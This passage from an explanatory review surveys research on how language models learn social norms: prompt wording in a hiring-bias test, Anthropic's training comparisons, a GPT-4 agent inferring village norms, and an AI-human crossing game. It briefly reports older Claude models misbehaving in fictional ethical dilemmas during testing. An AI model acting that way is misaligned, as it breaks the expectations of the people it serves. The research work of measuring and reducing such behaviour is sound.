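The direction of a forced choice is also hard to interpret, because the main test always put the privileged candidate first and all six models tended to pick the first candidate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared to favour privileged candidates when it made a choice, but it leaned slightly towards marginalised ones when the researchers averaged the results for hiring over both orders.

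The scores also depend on the wording of the prompts. In a simpler version of the prompts, removing the word "likely" cut the separation for GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, from 0.51 to 0.06. Removing "should" barely changed the scores, because the prompt still included the statement that the model was the sole decision-maker.

### Training on cases and on reasons

Developers can also teach a norm by training a model on examples of good behaviour, but the model may not follow the norm in situations the examples don't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared several kinds of training material on older Claude models. One of its tests measured how often a model misbehaved in fictional dilemmas.

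Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's score on that test but not on separate audits. Training the model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about the constitution that Anthropic, Claude's developer, wrote to explain how Claude should act and why.

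The weak result for direct training resembles the failure of NormGym's reinforcement learners in an unfamiliar room. Many rules are compatible with the same set of cases, so a model can fit every case without learning the rule the developer intended. An explanation rules out some of the other rules. But Anthropic had already written these norms down, so the experiments don't test whether a model could infer the reasons by watching people who never state them.

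### Joining a particular group

Training can give a model general manners, but the model still has to learn the norms of each group it joins. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) places a newcomer built from GPT-4 in a simulated village with five kinds of fruit. One or more chieftains announce which fruit everybody should harvest. The villagers follow fixed instructions and criticise anyone who harvests the wrong fruit. The newcomer has to find out which chieftain, if any, the villagers obey.

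Before it acts, the newcomer predicts whether the villagers would criticise each option and whether each chieftain would. It weights each chieftain by how well that chieftain's verdicts match the villagers' criticism. It then avoids whatever the chieftain with the highest weight would condemn.

When the villagers obeyed one of several chieftains, at least 90% of the newcomer's harvests followed that chieftain in every setting. An ordinary GPT-4 agent without this procedure often failed to settle on the right fruit. In another experiment, all the villagers ignored the only chieftain. With five villagers to criticise it, the newcomer almost completely stopped harvesting the chieftain's fruit. The ordinary agent kept harvesting a lot of it, although nobody else did and the villagers complained. It seems to have given more weight to a stated rule than to the behaviour and sanctions it observed.

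The sanctions in this village are unusually easy to learn from. One villager comes close to stating the rule in a criticism that includes the words "in this community we are supposed to harvest berries". NormGym's red crosses, by contrast, come with no explanation. The villagers' harvests and criticism also always agree, so the experiment can't show which the newcomer learned more from. Sarkar and colleagues ran each setting only three times.

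Writing a group's norms into the prompt avoids the problem if somebody has already worked them out. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, studied a game in which one player controls a pedestrian and the other a car at a crossing. Changing speed costs points, the first to cross earns a bonus, and a collision costs both players dearly. The researchers recorded 3,456 games among 96 people and compared the games that went well with those that went badly. They found three principles behind the good ones:

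- The outcome becomes clear early.
- One player claims priority and the other yields.
- The player with the better starting position and speed usually goes first.

They then put five language models into 6,924 moments from the recorded games. Given only a description of the game, three of the models created a higher risk of collision than people did but were no more likely to cross first. A fourth crossed first more often but also took more risks, and GPT-5.4-Mini was safer than people but yielded too much. Telling the models to work out the other player's intentions before acting did not significantly reduce the risk. With the three principles in the prompt, the DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama models had fewer expected collisions than people and still crossed first about as often.

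Yang and colleagues also trained smaller, faster models on the principles to play live games against people. The total score was nearly four times that of a baseline strategy and 43% higher than when two people played each other.

The researchers, not the language models, discovered the principles, and they did so by using the scores to tell good games from bad ones. A newcomer watching a real crossing would have no scores to use. The principles also may not be norms in the full sense, because players were punished only by losing points and nobody had a chance to disapprove. A driver who ignored the principles might therefore lack skill rather than be breaking a norm.
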